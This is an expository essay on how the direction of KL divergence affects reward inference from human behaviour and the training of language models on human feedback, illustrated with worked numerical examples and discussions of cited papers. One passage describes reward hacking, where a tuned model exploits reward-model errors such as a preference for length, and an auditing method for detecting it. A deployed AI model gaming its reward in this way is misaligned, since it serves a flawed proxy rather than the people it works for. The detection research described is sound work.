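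For example, a woman shops at one of two grocers. On half her trips their prices differ by £1, and on the other half by £10. Each pound is worth one unit to her and she follows the exponential rule, except that on 2 per cent of trips she is distracted and picks a shop at random. She goes to the dearer shop on 27.4 per cent of the £1 trips and 1.0 per cent of the £10 trips. Without distraction, she would go to the dearer shop on only one £10 trip in 22,000.

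Fitting the plain exponential rule, with a single weight for the value of a pound, gives a weight of 0.61 under forward KL and 0.96 under reverse KL, which is much closer to the true value of 1. Under forward KL, each expensive mistake adds a penalty that grows in proportion to the weight, and this pulls the estimate down. Under reverse KL, a model that gives the £10 mistake zero probability incurs a penalty of only −log 0.99, or 0.01, so the weight can fit the £1 trips and leave the £10 mistakes unexplained.

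That works because her trips to the more expensive shop are mistakes. If she went there because no other shop stocked her mother's favourite biscuits, the same 1 per cent of trips would reflect something she cares about, and reverse KL would ignore it. Adding a slip rate to the model is safer. Both directions of KL then recover a weight of 1 and a slip rate of 2 per cent.

### Wrong rewards that fit perfectly

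Suppose a woman counts tomorrow's rewards half as much as today's, and she splits her choices evenly between a treat worth 1 unit today and a concert tomorrow. The concert must be worth 2 units to her. A system that assumes she counts tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 times today's infers that it is worth 1.11. Both explanations predict an even split, so they score the same under any divergence.

Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out which errors of this kind the standard choice rules are robust to. It assumes that the system always finds a reward that reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, so its results hold whatever divergence the system minimises.

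Boltzmann rationality assumes that choice probabilities rise exponentially with the value of each action, where that value is calculated as if the person acts optimally afterwards. Even if the person actually follows a different rule, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as she takes every action with some probability and her best actions most often. If the system also needs to rank every pair of policies correctly, the only error Boltzmann rationality tolerates is a wrong temperature, meaning a wrong overall level of randomness. Under the same requirement, the soft-optimal rule tolerates only a wrong weight on the entropy bonus. The assumption that people always choose optimally tolerates no errors.

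None of the three rules is robust to a wrong discount or wrong beliefs about how the world responds to actions. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the resulting errors using a distance between rewards that ignores potential shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. They proved that any error in the assumed discount, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 or more away from the true one.

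They explain the result with a traveller who can go straight to her destination or stop on the way. Suppose all her true rewards are zero, so she stops half the time, and her discount factor is 0.90, but the system assumes it is 0.91. The system could infer that stopping is worth 91 units and moving on afterwards is worth −100, because 91 − 0.91 × 100 is zero, which matches her choices. With her actual discount factor, however, these rewards favour stopping by 91 − 90, or one unit, which implies that she stops 73 per cent of the time. Rewards ten times as large would still match her choices under the assumed discount factor, but the error would be ten units.

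The example depends on large rewards that almost cancel, and a penalty on large rewards would rule them out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward class might avoid some of their negative results, if the class still contains the true reward.

An observer who is mistaken about the outcomes of someone's actions can infer the reverse of her preference. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, someone walks on a slippery grid, where trying to go right takes her right, up and right, or down and right with equal chance. Suppose she values the diagonal moves to the right at 2 units each and moving straight right at −1. Trying to go right then gives her an average reward of 1, and if moves to the left have the opposite rewards, she tends to head right. An observer who thinks the ground is firm concludes that she likes going straight right, although on firm ground she would head left.

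They also proved that no continuous choice rule protects against small changes in behaviour. If someone picks tea over coffee 50.1 per cent of the time and the system believes it is 49.9 per cent, the inferred preference is the opposite of the true one, although the forward KL between the two is only 0.000008. This theorem is less worrying than it sounds because the distance ignores scale, so reversing a preference that the person barely has counts as the largest possible error. The results about discounts and outcomes are more serious because they also apply to people with strong preferences.

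Inferring the choice rule from the data along with the reward doesn't work by itself, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018. A commuter who always takes the bridge may like it and choose well, hate it and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and cross it out of habit. Each pair of a reward and a choice rule predicts exactly the same trips, so changing the divergence can't help, since it is zero for all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help either, because absurd pairs like the last two can be about as simple as any. The observer needs some independent knowledge of how the person chooses.

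### How accurate does the choice rule need to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct choice rule gives a nearly correct reward. They measured the rule's error by forward KL, which averages over what the person does, because the demonstrations come from that person. They proved one pessimistic theorem and one optimistic theorem about this question.

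The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. It shows that, for any finite record of choices and any assumed rule for how people choose, one can construct a hypothetical person whose reward the system gets badly wrong. This is true even if the person's deviation from the rule must be arbitrarily small in every state and under every reward.

For example, suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the only recorded setting is 0.9. Under the assumed rule, this suggests a taste for high numbers. But suppose people with a taste for very low numbers are a billion times more likely than the rule predicts to choose a setting within a window around 0.9 that is only 10⁻¹⁵ wide. They still choose a setting in that window only about one time in a million, so the forward KL between their choices and the assumed rule is about 0.00002, and the reverse KL is smaller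 still. Yet the recorded setting is now overwhelming evidence for a taste for very low numbers.

Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice. In the dial example, recording more settings would correct the error, because nearly all of the person's other settings would fall outside the window and follow the assumed rule. Minimising a different divergence would not correct it if only one setting were recorded.

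The optimistic theorem assumes that the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c as the reward weights change. Write θ\* for the true weights and θ̂ for the weights that best fit a very long record. Then

(c/2) × (squared distance between θ̂ and θ\*) ≤ KL(person || model at θ\*) − KL(person || model at θ̂).

The right-hand side is at most KL(person || model at θ\*), the error in the choice rule, so halving that error halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

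This argument works for forward KL because maximum likelihood minimises it and the curvature condition rules out a second, distant minimum. It doesn't apply to reverse KL, which had two equally good slopes, 3.46 and −3.46, for the woman with a daughter in each town, although her log-likelihood had a single peak. Reverse KL did better on the distracted shopper, but forward KL has a guarantee of this kind.

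The guarantee can be weak, however. For a single choice between two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. If p can be as low as 1 per cent, c is at most 0.0099, and an error of 0.001 in the choice rule allows an error of 0.45 in the reward. Hong and colleagues also bound the error in the rule when the system assumes the wrong discount. With four actions and rewards between −1 and 1, assuming a discount of 0.95 when the true one is 0.90 gives a bound of 80 on the forward KL, too loose to be informative.

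Their experiments give better results than these bounds suggest. One set used simulated grids with lava, a modest reward at a waypoint and a larger, unknown reward at the goal. These experiments varied how short-sighted the demonstrator was or how far she underestimated the risk of slipping. Another used a spacecraft-landing game in which the position of the landing pad was unknown. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed rule for the demonstrator's choices approached the true one.

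Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people, then moved the assumed rule in steps from near-optimal play towards this policy. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

These tests favour the method, since each had only one unknown number and the theory assumes that perfect data would determine the reward uniquely. Skalse and Abate object to that assumption, which most real tasks violate, and call the curvature condition opaque. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because assuming the wrong discount can cause unlimited error when the inferred reward can change to compensate for it, but much less when the only unknown is the location of a landing pad.

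*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) supports working on better choice rules even if they remain imperfect. In random decision problems and simulated driving, assuming Boltzmann rationality when the person had some other bias made the inferred rewards much worse. Assuming the right type of bias, even with a wrong parameter, often gave far better results. A robot that allowed for short-sightedness but modelled the wrong kind still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. These comparisons varied the choice rule but not the divergence.

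### Ninety-nine roads that are nearly the same

A driver can turn left onto a single road into town, or right into a district with 99 routes that differ only by a corner or two. Every route takes 20 minutes. She has no preference and turns left half the time.

If all 100 routes have a reward of zero, the exponential rule for whole routes predicts that she turns left 1 per cent of the time. To reach 50 per cent, the left route needs an extra reward r with

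exp(r) = 99, so r = log 99 = 4.6.

With that bonus, the model fits her turns perfectly and every divergence is zero. If the council then closes all but one of the right-hand routes, the model predicts that she will turn left 99 per cent of the time, but she still splits her trips evenly.

The error can also distort the weight on a meaningful feature, such as travel time. Suppose the left route takes 21 minutes and the reward depends only on travel time. Under the best fit, she then gains 4.6 units of reward from each additional minute in the car, and a navigation system trained on that reward would favour the slowest route into town.

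The error comes from treating the economists' hidden shocks as independent across routes. With 99 independent shocks, there are 99 chances that a route will turn out better than expected. That assumption would be reasonable for 99 different restaurants, which together could be expected to draw more customers than one. But routes that share nearly all their streets also share traffic and weather, so together they offer hardly more chances than a single route.

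Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction in *LESS is More* (2020). They divide each route's weight by its total similarity to the available routes:

P(route) ∝ exp(R(route)) / Σ similarity(route, route′),

where the sum includes the route itself and similarity depends on the routes' features. If similarity runs from 0 to 1 and the 99 routes count as identical, each has a total of 99, and together they have the same weight as the single road on the left. The inferred bonus is then zero, as it should be.

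A simpler version of the correction treats routes as duplicates only when their features match exactly. It would not help the driver, because 99 routes with slightly different features would count as 99 separate options and the rule would reduce to the ordinary exponential one. Bobu and colleagues therefore use a gradual measure of similarity, but someone has to choose it, and the inferred bonus depends on the choice:

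| Similarity between any two right-hand routes | Inferred bonus for turning left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 4.60 |

All four rows fit her turns perfectly. To choose among them, an observer needs other evidence, such as how her turns change when some routes close.

Transport economists have long dealt with the same problem. Tran and colleagues describe both corrections that reduce the weight of overlapping routes and models in which similar routes share part of their hidden shock. A newer approach divides traffic among individual roads, with a convex penalty that stops it all from going to the best route. Routes that share a road then share its traffic too, and nobody has to list the routes.

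They also point out that analysts don't see which routes a traveller considered. If the driver knows only two of the 99 routes, the ordinary exponential rule gives a bonus of log 2, or 0.69, when applied to those two, but 4.6 when applied to the full map.

### Total reward or regret

Some systems learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person sees two short segments of behaviour, for example two clips of a robot walking, and says which she prefers. The usual rule says that the log-odds of preferring the first are the total reward in the first segment minus the total in the second. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people judge segments by regret instead, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point:

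regret = best total from the start − (reward in the segment + best total from its end).

Under their rule, the log-odds of preferring the first segment are the second segment's regret minus the first's.

The two rules can make very different predictions. Suppose a robot is ten steps from home and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it gets there. In one clip it takes three steps towards home, and in the other it takes three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual rule predicts an even split. The first clip has zero regret. The second ends 13 steps from home, so the whole trip would take 16 steps instead of 10, which gives a regret of 6. The regret rule therefore predicts that a person prefers the first clip 99.8 per cent of the time.

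If she answers by regret but the system assumes total reward, it must account for a difference of six units over three steps, so it infers that a step towards home is worth two units more than a step away. This inferred reward reproduces her answers exactly, so changing the divergence would make no difference. It also leads the robot home, but if the owner moves to a house in the opposite direction, the robot still walks towards the old one, whereas the true reward of −1 per step would send it to the new one. Knox and colleagues later described this error as mistaking an action's advantage (how it compares with the best action available) for its reward.

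The opposite error is also possible. If she adds up the reward and has no preference between the clips, a system that assumes she chooses by regret infers that walking away from home is no mistake, and therefore that getting home doesn't matter.

Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. They also report that rewards learned under the regret rule led to better policies. The main objection to regret is that people need to know the best possible continuation to judge it. Someone comparing two clips of a beginner's game of Go may not know the best continuation, and may count captured stones instead. Regret is also harder to compute, because the system has to find the best behaviour for each candidate reward before it can predict an answer.

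The two rules give the same predictions when both segments start in the same place and run to the end of the task, because nothing comes afterwards to evaluate. Showing people complete trips from a common starting point would therefore remove the need to choose between the rules, but the clips would be longer and people would give fewer answers.

### People who disagree

The answers often come from many people. Suppose 60 per cent of a group rank three options A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Then 60 per cent prefer A to both B and C, and everyone prefers B to C. Researchers ask about each pair equally often, pool the answers, and fit one reward per option by maximum likelihood, assuming that the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their rewards.

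No set of rewards fits these choices exactly. If A's reward exceeds B's by log(60/40) and B's exceeds C's by much more, A should beat C even more often than B does. But A beats C only 60 per cent of the time. With C's reward set to zero, the best fit gives A 1.24 and B 1.55, so B ranks first even though a majority prefers A to both B and C.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained this result in a 2023 paper on preference learning. When all pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards follow the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to an option's reward is its observed wins minus its predicted wins, so the two are equal at the best fit. An option with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the rewards must rank the options in the same order as their observed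 wins. Per round of three comparisons, A wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B wins 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and C wins 0.4.

The proof relies on the fact that minimising forward KL makes the predicted totals match the observed ones. Minimising reverse KL does not guarantee this match, so it could in principle order the options differently. Reverse KL is infinite if B beats C every time, so we assume that 2 per cent of the answers about B and C are slips to keep it finite. The table gives both fits for this group and for a second group, in which 65 per cent rank the options A, B, C and 35 per cent rank them B, C, A.

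| Group | Divergence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | Forward KL | 1.19 | 1.47 | 0 |
| 60/40 | Reverse KL | 1.83 | 2.12 | 0 |
| 65/35 | Forward KL | 1.46 | 1.51 | 0 |
| 65/35 | Reverse KL | 2.33 | 2.27 | 0 |

For the 60/40 group, reversing the KL widens the gap between C and the other two but barely changes B's lead over A, so the order stays the same. For the 65/35 group, the narrow lead switches from B under forward KL to A under reverse KL.

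The order changes because reverse KL measures the error for each pair in log-odds and gives most weight to pairs to which the model gives nearly even odds. Once A and B are both well ahead of C, comparisons with C carry little weight, so the order depends mostly on the comparison between A and B, which A wins 65 per cent of the time. Reverse KL doesn't always follow the majority, though, since in the 60/40 group it still ranks B above the option that the majority prefers.

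The questions people are asked can matter more than the divergence. B ranks first because it nearly always wins its comparisons with C. If researchers ask people to compare B with C less than about 36 per cent as often as each of the other pairs, forward KL puts A first in the 60/40 group. If the same people choose from all three options at once, 60 per cent pick A and 40 per cent pick B. The exponential rule then puts A ahead of B by 0.41, with C far behind.

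Putting B first may be reasonable, since everybody ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent rank A last. Some people would deliberately choose the Borda count for that reason. Others would object that B beats A only because C is included, and almost nobody would choose C. A designer who fits one reward to pooled answers has adopted a voting rule, perhaps without noticing.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. If the scores follow bell curves, the model can fit the 60/40 group's answers almost exactly by giving A a spread much wider than the gap between B and C. A's average is then above B's, and its wide spread shows the designer that people disagree about A. She can choose A for its higher average or B because nearly everyone finds it acceptable.

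A system can also fit a separate reward to each person or to each of several types of people. That requires keeping each person's answers together, because the pooled percentages don't show whether people disagree with one another or are each inconsistent. In the 60/40 group, 60 per cent of people prefer A to both rivals. If everybody instead answered each comparison at random, with a 60 per cent chance of picking A, 36 per cent would pick A both times.

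## Which divergences are minimised when language models learn from people?

Developers typically teach a language model what people want in three steps. First, they fine-tune it on responses that people wrote. Then they fit a reward model to people's comparisons between responses. Finally, they train the language model (the policy) to score highly on the reward model, while penalising it for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one. Each step minimises a divergence, but only the first two compare a model with human data. In papers on the third step, "reverse KL" usually means KL(policy || reference).

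Suppose a developer asks the residents of a town whether it should close its high street to cars. Seventy per cent write "yes" and 30 per cent write "no". When she shows residents both answers, 70 per cent prefer "yes". What happens to the minority's answer in each step?

### Fine-tuning on human text

Sun describes writing as a sequence of choices. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Adding that token to the end of the text produces the next state, with no randomness. Sun and van der Schaar add that writing has no built-in reward like winning a game, so the developer has to construct one from human data.

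Fine-tuning maximises the probability of the human responses, so it minimises KL(people || model), the forward KL over whole responses. By the chain rule, this is the sum of the divergences between people's next-token distribution and the model's, averaged over the beginnings of people's responses. In the town, the best-fitting model answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent, which makes the divergence zero.

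Matching states failed for the café customer because each state recorded only where she was. In text, each state records everything written so far, and the last state is the complete response. A model that matches how often people reach each state therefore also matches how often they write each complete response. The longer record also helps when data from different people are pooled, such as the customer who usually stays and the one who usually switches. A language model can give staying a higher probability after a run of stays, and likewise for switching.

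Sun shows that forward KL between state-action pairs still gives earlier tokens more weight than forward KL between whole responses does, just as it gave more weight to the walker's first corner. The weights make no difference if the model can fit people's text exactly.

Whose text the average runs over matters more. If a model writes ten sentences and has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a false claim in each, about 18 per cent of its responses will contain one. Careful human writers rarely make such claims, so fine-tuning on their text gives almost no weight to how the model continues after making one. Reverse KL over responses averages over the model's own text, so it would weight these cases by how often the model produces them. But computing it requires knowing how likely a person would be to write each continuation of a text that no person wrote.

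Sun proposes using a classifier to avoid this problem, as adversarial imitation does. The paper is a set of preliminary notes without experiments. Its reverse-KL objectives are printed with the wrong sign, so they would train the model to write whatever the classifier rates as least human.

The difference between human text and the model's own text may also explain why fine-tuning can make a model forget more than reinforcement learning does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better because it adjusts responses that the model already produces and can leave the rest unchanged. This is unexpected because fine-tuning minimises forward KL, which covers every mode, but these are only the modes of the data it is given. If the new data contain no French, nothing in the fine-tuning loss preserves the model's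 French.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Under the usual rule for comparisons, the log-odds of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ are R(y₁) − R(y₂), where R is the reward model. The developer fits R by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log P over the answers people gave, where P is the probability the rule assigns to each answer. This is maximum likelihood again, so it minimises forward KL, but over answers to comparisons rather than over responses. In the town, the fitted reward gap between "yes" and "no" is log(70/30), or about 0.85, and the divergence is again zero.

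Real comparison data are much sparser than this. Sun points out that chess ratings rest on many games between relatively few players, while a typical preference dataset has almost as many responses as comparisons. Most pairs therefore have a single recorded answer, which puts all the probability on one response. Reverse KL to that raw record is infinite, as it was for the café that the woman never visited. Forward KL for an isolated pair keeps falling as the gap in reward grows. The inferred strength of preference then depends on how the network generalises from similar responses and on when training stops.

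Sun also objects to using one scale for prompts of very different difficulty, comparing it to a single rating for chess, Go and poker. Sun proposes dividing the reward gap by a measure of how hard the two responses are to judge. If that measure were 2 for the town's answers instead of 1, the same 70/30 split would imply a gap of 1.69. Both versions fit the split perfectly, so the difference between their gaps comes from the choice rule. When people disagree about three or more responses, the fit also ranks them by the Borda count described earlier.

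### What the KL penalty does

In the third step, the policy π maximises

average of R(y) − β KL(π || reference),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) calls distribution collapse. To see what the penalty does, write the objective as a single sum:

Σ π(y) [ R(y) − β log( π(y) / reference(y) ) ] = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ reference(y) exp(R(y)/β) ] ).

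The expression in square brackets on the right isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

target(y) = reference(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is then −β KL(π || target) + β log Z, where the target is the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward. Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the objective means minimising KL(π || target), which is a reverse KL.

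In the town, the target's odds of "yes" to "no" are

(70/30) × exp(0.85/β).

With β = 1, the residents' split counts twice, once through the fine-tuned reference and once through the reward, so the policy answers "yes" 84 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the split counts eleven times, and the policy answers "no" about once in 11,000 responses. The minority's answer has almost disappeared even though all three divergences are zero, since fine-tuning and reward modelling both fitted the residents perfectly and the last step fitted its own target perfectly.

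*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under this penalty gives every response some probability if the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it only shows that the probability is above zero. It could be one in 11,000, and in practice it can be far smaller. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. At a commonly used β of 0.001, the better one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

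Raising β protects more of the reference's variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity and helps generalisation if the base model is already capable, but hinders learning if it is weak. Another option is to add an entropy bonus with weight γ. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) shows that this flattens the reference. In the town, replacing β = 1 with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 raises the share of "no" answers from 16 to 22 per cent.

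### Reversing the penalty

A developer can also penalise KL(reference || policy), which this literature calls forward KL. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero gives a different target:

target(y) = β reference(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training on this objective doesn't follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual intuition about covering modes needn't apply.

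The table shows the share of "no" answers in the best policy for the town, compared with 30 per cent in the reference policy. The last two rows use the chi-squared divergence from the canteen example.

| Penalty | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(policy \|\| reference) | 15.5% | 0.009% |
| KL(reference \|\| policy) | 17.7% | 3.3% |
| Half chi-squared | 12.2% | 0 |
| KL(policy \|\| reference) + half chi-squared | 21.5% | 0.04% |

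GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters less than β, the differences in reward and the reference's probabilities. The first column supports this, since the two KL penalties barely differ at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the direction matters more. In 100 responses, a reader would expect about three "no" answers under one penalty and none under the other, although both penalties drastically reduce the minority's share.

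If the reward model scored the two answers equally, both KL penalties would preserve the 70/30 split at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues point out a drawback of this, that training never makes a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. If the rare answer has a higher reward, which one dominates depends on β. In one of their simulations, the more common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one a reward of 1. The reference model made the more common answer e^1.9 times as likely, so by the formula the dominant answer should change at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. In the simulation, it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

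### Direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under KL(policy || reference) gives

R(y) = β log( π(y) / reference(y) ) + β log Z.

Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when people compare them. The predicted log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ are

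β log( π(y₁) / reference(y₁) ) − β log( π(y₂) / reference(y₂) ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to make people's recorded comparisons as probable as possible under this formula. It therefore minimises forward KL over answers to comparisons, as reward modelling does. The KL penalty no longer appears as a term in the loss, but it still determines the implicit reward, meaning the reward that a given policy represents.

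At β = 0.1, DPO fits the town's 70/30 comparisons exactly with a policy that answers "no" once in 11,000 responses. A policy can therefore predict people's preferences perfectly and still almost never give the answer that 30 per cent of them prefer.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) extends DPO to other f-divergences. The implicit reward becomes β f′(u) plus a constant, where u = π(y)/reference(y), which is the same form as for the canteen customer. The penalty the analyst assumed for the customer affected the inferred strength of preference, but in DPO the comparisons fix that strength, so the developer's choice of penalty changes the model's behaviour instead. DPO at β = 0.1 with the KL(reference || policy) penalty would give the 3.3 per cent in the table.

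The method requires that f′ be undefined at u = 0, and the chi-squared row shows why. Its f′(u) = u − 1 stays finite at zero. In the town, u can't exceed 1/0.7 for "yes" or fall below zero for "no", so at β = 0.1 the largest possible reward gap is 0.14. People's answers imply a gap of 0.85, which no policy can represent. In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed combining chi-squared with KL, which makes the implicit reward β(u + log u). Because log u falls without limit as u approaches zero, a policy can represent any reward gap, while the u term discourages making any response much more likely than it was under the reference. They designed the combination to stop policies from exploiting errors in sparse preference data, and in the town it does little for the minority.

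*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) notes that theoretical work has mostly studied KL(policy || reference), and it extends the analysis to general f-divergences. All of these variants use f to compare the policy with the reference, but still use forward KL to compare people's answers with the predicted answers.

### Inferring a reward from a tuned model

An observer can also use the implicit reward formula to infer what training rewarded, by comparing the model before and after training. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this to look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward model. For example, a model may write longer answers because the reward model favours length.

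For each prompt, a separate network is trained to pick out the tuned model's response from a set of five, the other four of which come from the original model. The network's optimal score for a response is the log of the response's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the original, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The loss is cross-entropy, so the fit minimises forward KL over which of the five responses came from the tuned model.

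They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five reward models whose scores they knew. The rank correlation between reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the text elsewhere claims at least 0.89 in every case. They also trained new policies to recreate the tuned model's behaviour:

| Policy | True reward | KL(policy \|\| tuned model) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 0.046 |
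| Fine-tuned on the tuned model's responses | 3.78 | 0.044 |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 0.024 |
| DPO, with the tuned model's responses as preferred | 4.52 | 0.018 |
| Tuned model | 4.55 | 0 |

The reconstructed reward recovered most of the improvement. DPO did slightly better, but it doesn't produce a separate reward network to inspect. The comparison with fine-tuning is imperfect because fine-tuning minimises KL(tuned model || policy), while the last column measures KL(policy || tuned model).

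The method infers what the reward model rewarded, including its mistakes, which is what an auditor wants. Its output needs more care when used as evidence about people. The true reward gap between two answers is β times the difference between their log ratios, but Beigi and colleagues leave out β when they rearrange the formula. This doesn't change how answers are ranked, but it does change how strong the preferences appear. In the town with β = 0.1, the log ratios for "yes" and "no" differ by 8.47. An observer who took that as the reward gap would conclude that 99.98 per cent of residents prefer "yes", when only 70 per cent do.

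### Does the direction change how varied the answers are?

GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, across a range of β values and random seeds, the model ended up giving only a single answer, usually 1, which the original model produced more often.

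They attribute the collapse to the target, but under their own theory, equal rewards preserve the original ratio of 1s to 2s. A complete collapse must therefore have another cause, unless the original ratio was already extreme. Any run that settled on 2 contradicts the target. Training on a finite number of samples is a more likely explanation for those runs, because whichever answer comes up more often early on receives more reinforcement.

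GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of each good but rare answer just enough to make all good answers equally likely under the target. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. For the town, this would give a 50/50 split, which keeps the minority's answer but overstates its support.

Before training on creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer. After ordinary training, it averaged 3.88 to 3.96. With the adjusted reward, the average was 4.14 under the KL(policy || reference) penalty and 4.62 under KL(reference || policy). The standard errors are about 0.25, so the gap between the two directions could be due to chance. A second measure of diversity, based on differences in meaning, was lower than the original model's under every method.

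Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, by contrast, blame the divergence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. Their target distribution excludes incorrect proofs and keeps the original proportions among the correct ones. They approach it with a family of divergences indexed by α, from KL(target || policy) at α = 0 to KL(policy || target) at α = 1. Because the target stays the same as α varies, this tests the direction of the divergence more cleanly than changing a penalty, which also changes the target.

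They trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200, sampling 256 proofs for each. In the table, "easy" means that at least 80 per cent of the sampled proofs were correct.

| Training | Became easy | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| α = 0.999 | 68 | 6 | 16 |
| GRPO, strong penalty (β = 0.1) | 34 | 4 | 3 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 81 | 3 | 24 |

GRPO is a widely used training algorithm that scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same question. The first two rows support Kruszewski and colleagues. Moving towards KL(policy || target) makes more problems easy but loses more of those that the original model could solve only occasionally. The last two rows support GX-Chen and colleagues, because a strong penalty, with no change of direction, protected the rare proofs as well as α = 0.25 did. So the direction of the divergence and the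 strength of the penalty both seem to matter. The evidence comes from one base model and one kind of task, with a proof checker in place of human judgement. Kruszewski and colleagues also say they haven't separated the effect of the final optimum from that of how training gets there.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that minimising KL(target || policy) is difficult because nobody can sample directly from the target. It instead builds an approximate target from each group of sampled answers. Kruszewski and colleagues sample from the policy and weight each answer by target(y)/policy(y). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the outcome's probability. Treating the divided reward as fixed during an update gives the gradient of KL(target || policy), with a target proportional to reward. All these methods learn only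 from answers that the policy produces, so a view that the model never expresses in training gets no weight. A view that it expresses very rarely gets a huge and unstable weight, which Kruszewski and colleagues cap.

Experiments that reverse a penalty have given conflicting results, partly because they hold the policy close to different things:

- *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compares the policy with the original model. KL(policy || original) led to a single style of solution and KL(original || policy) to several, and the single-style model did worse on unfamiliar tasks.
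- *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compares it with the version of the policy that generated the latest samples. Putting the policy first gave better final performance, and putting it second gave steadier training.
- *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compares it with a distribution derived from the current policy, and found that putting the policy second worked much better.

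The earlier result that reverse KL did better on mathematics has a similar limitation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* suggests that forward KL kept more randomness than mathematics needs, which could be an advantage in a task where people want different answers.

A programming detail can also reverse the direction of the KL penalty. Training code often estimates the penalty on sampled answers, then differentiates the estimate while treating the samples as fixed. If the estimate is log(policy/reference), its average gradient is zero, so there is no penalty. Another common estimate is v − 1 − log v, where v = reference/policy. Its average value is KL(policy || reference), but differentiating it this way gives the gradient of KL(reference || policy). GX-Chen and colleagues say that GRPO may have accidentally used KL(reference || policy) for this reason.

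The mistake may do little harm when the policy stays near the reference, because the two directions of KL divergence are then almost equal. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that penalties in either direction gave a similar trade-off between reward and distance from the reference when an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on mathematics. The paper suggests that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for this to hold.

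These experiments counted proofs, integers and styles of solution, not opinions. *Beyond Reverse KL* cites a 2023 finding by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues that models tuned on human feedback can express a limited range of political views, and it treats the KL(policy || reference) penalty as a plausible cause. But a small β or a reward model that favours majority views could produce the same narrowing. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter could fine-tune a model on a population whose views are known, then vary the direction of the KL penalty, β and the reward gap one at a time and count how often the model still expresses each view.
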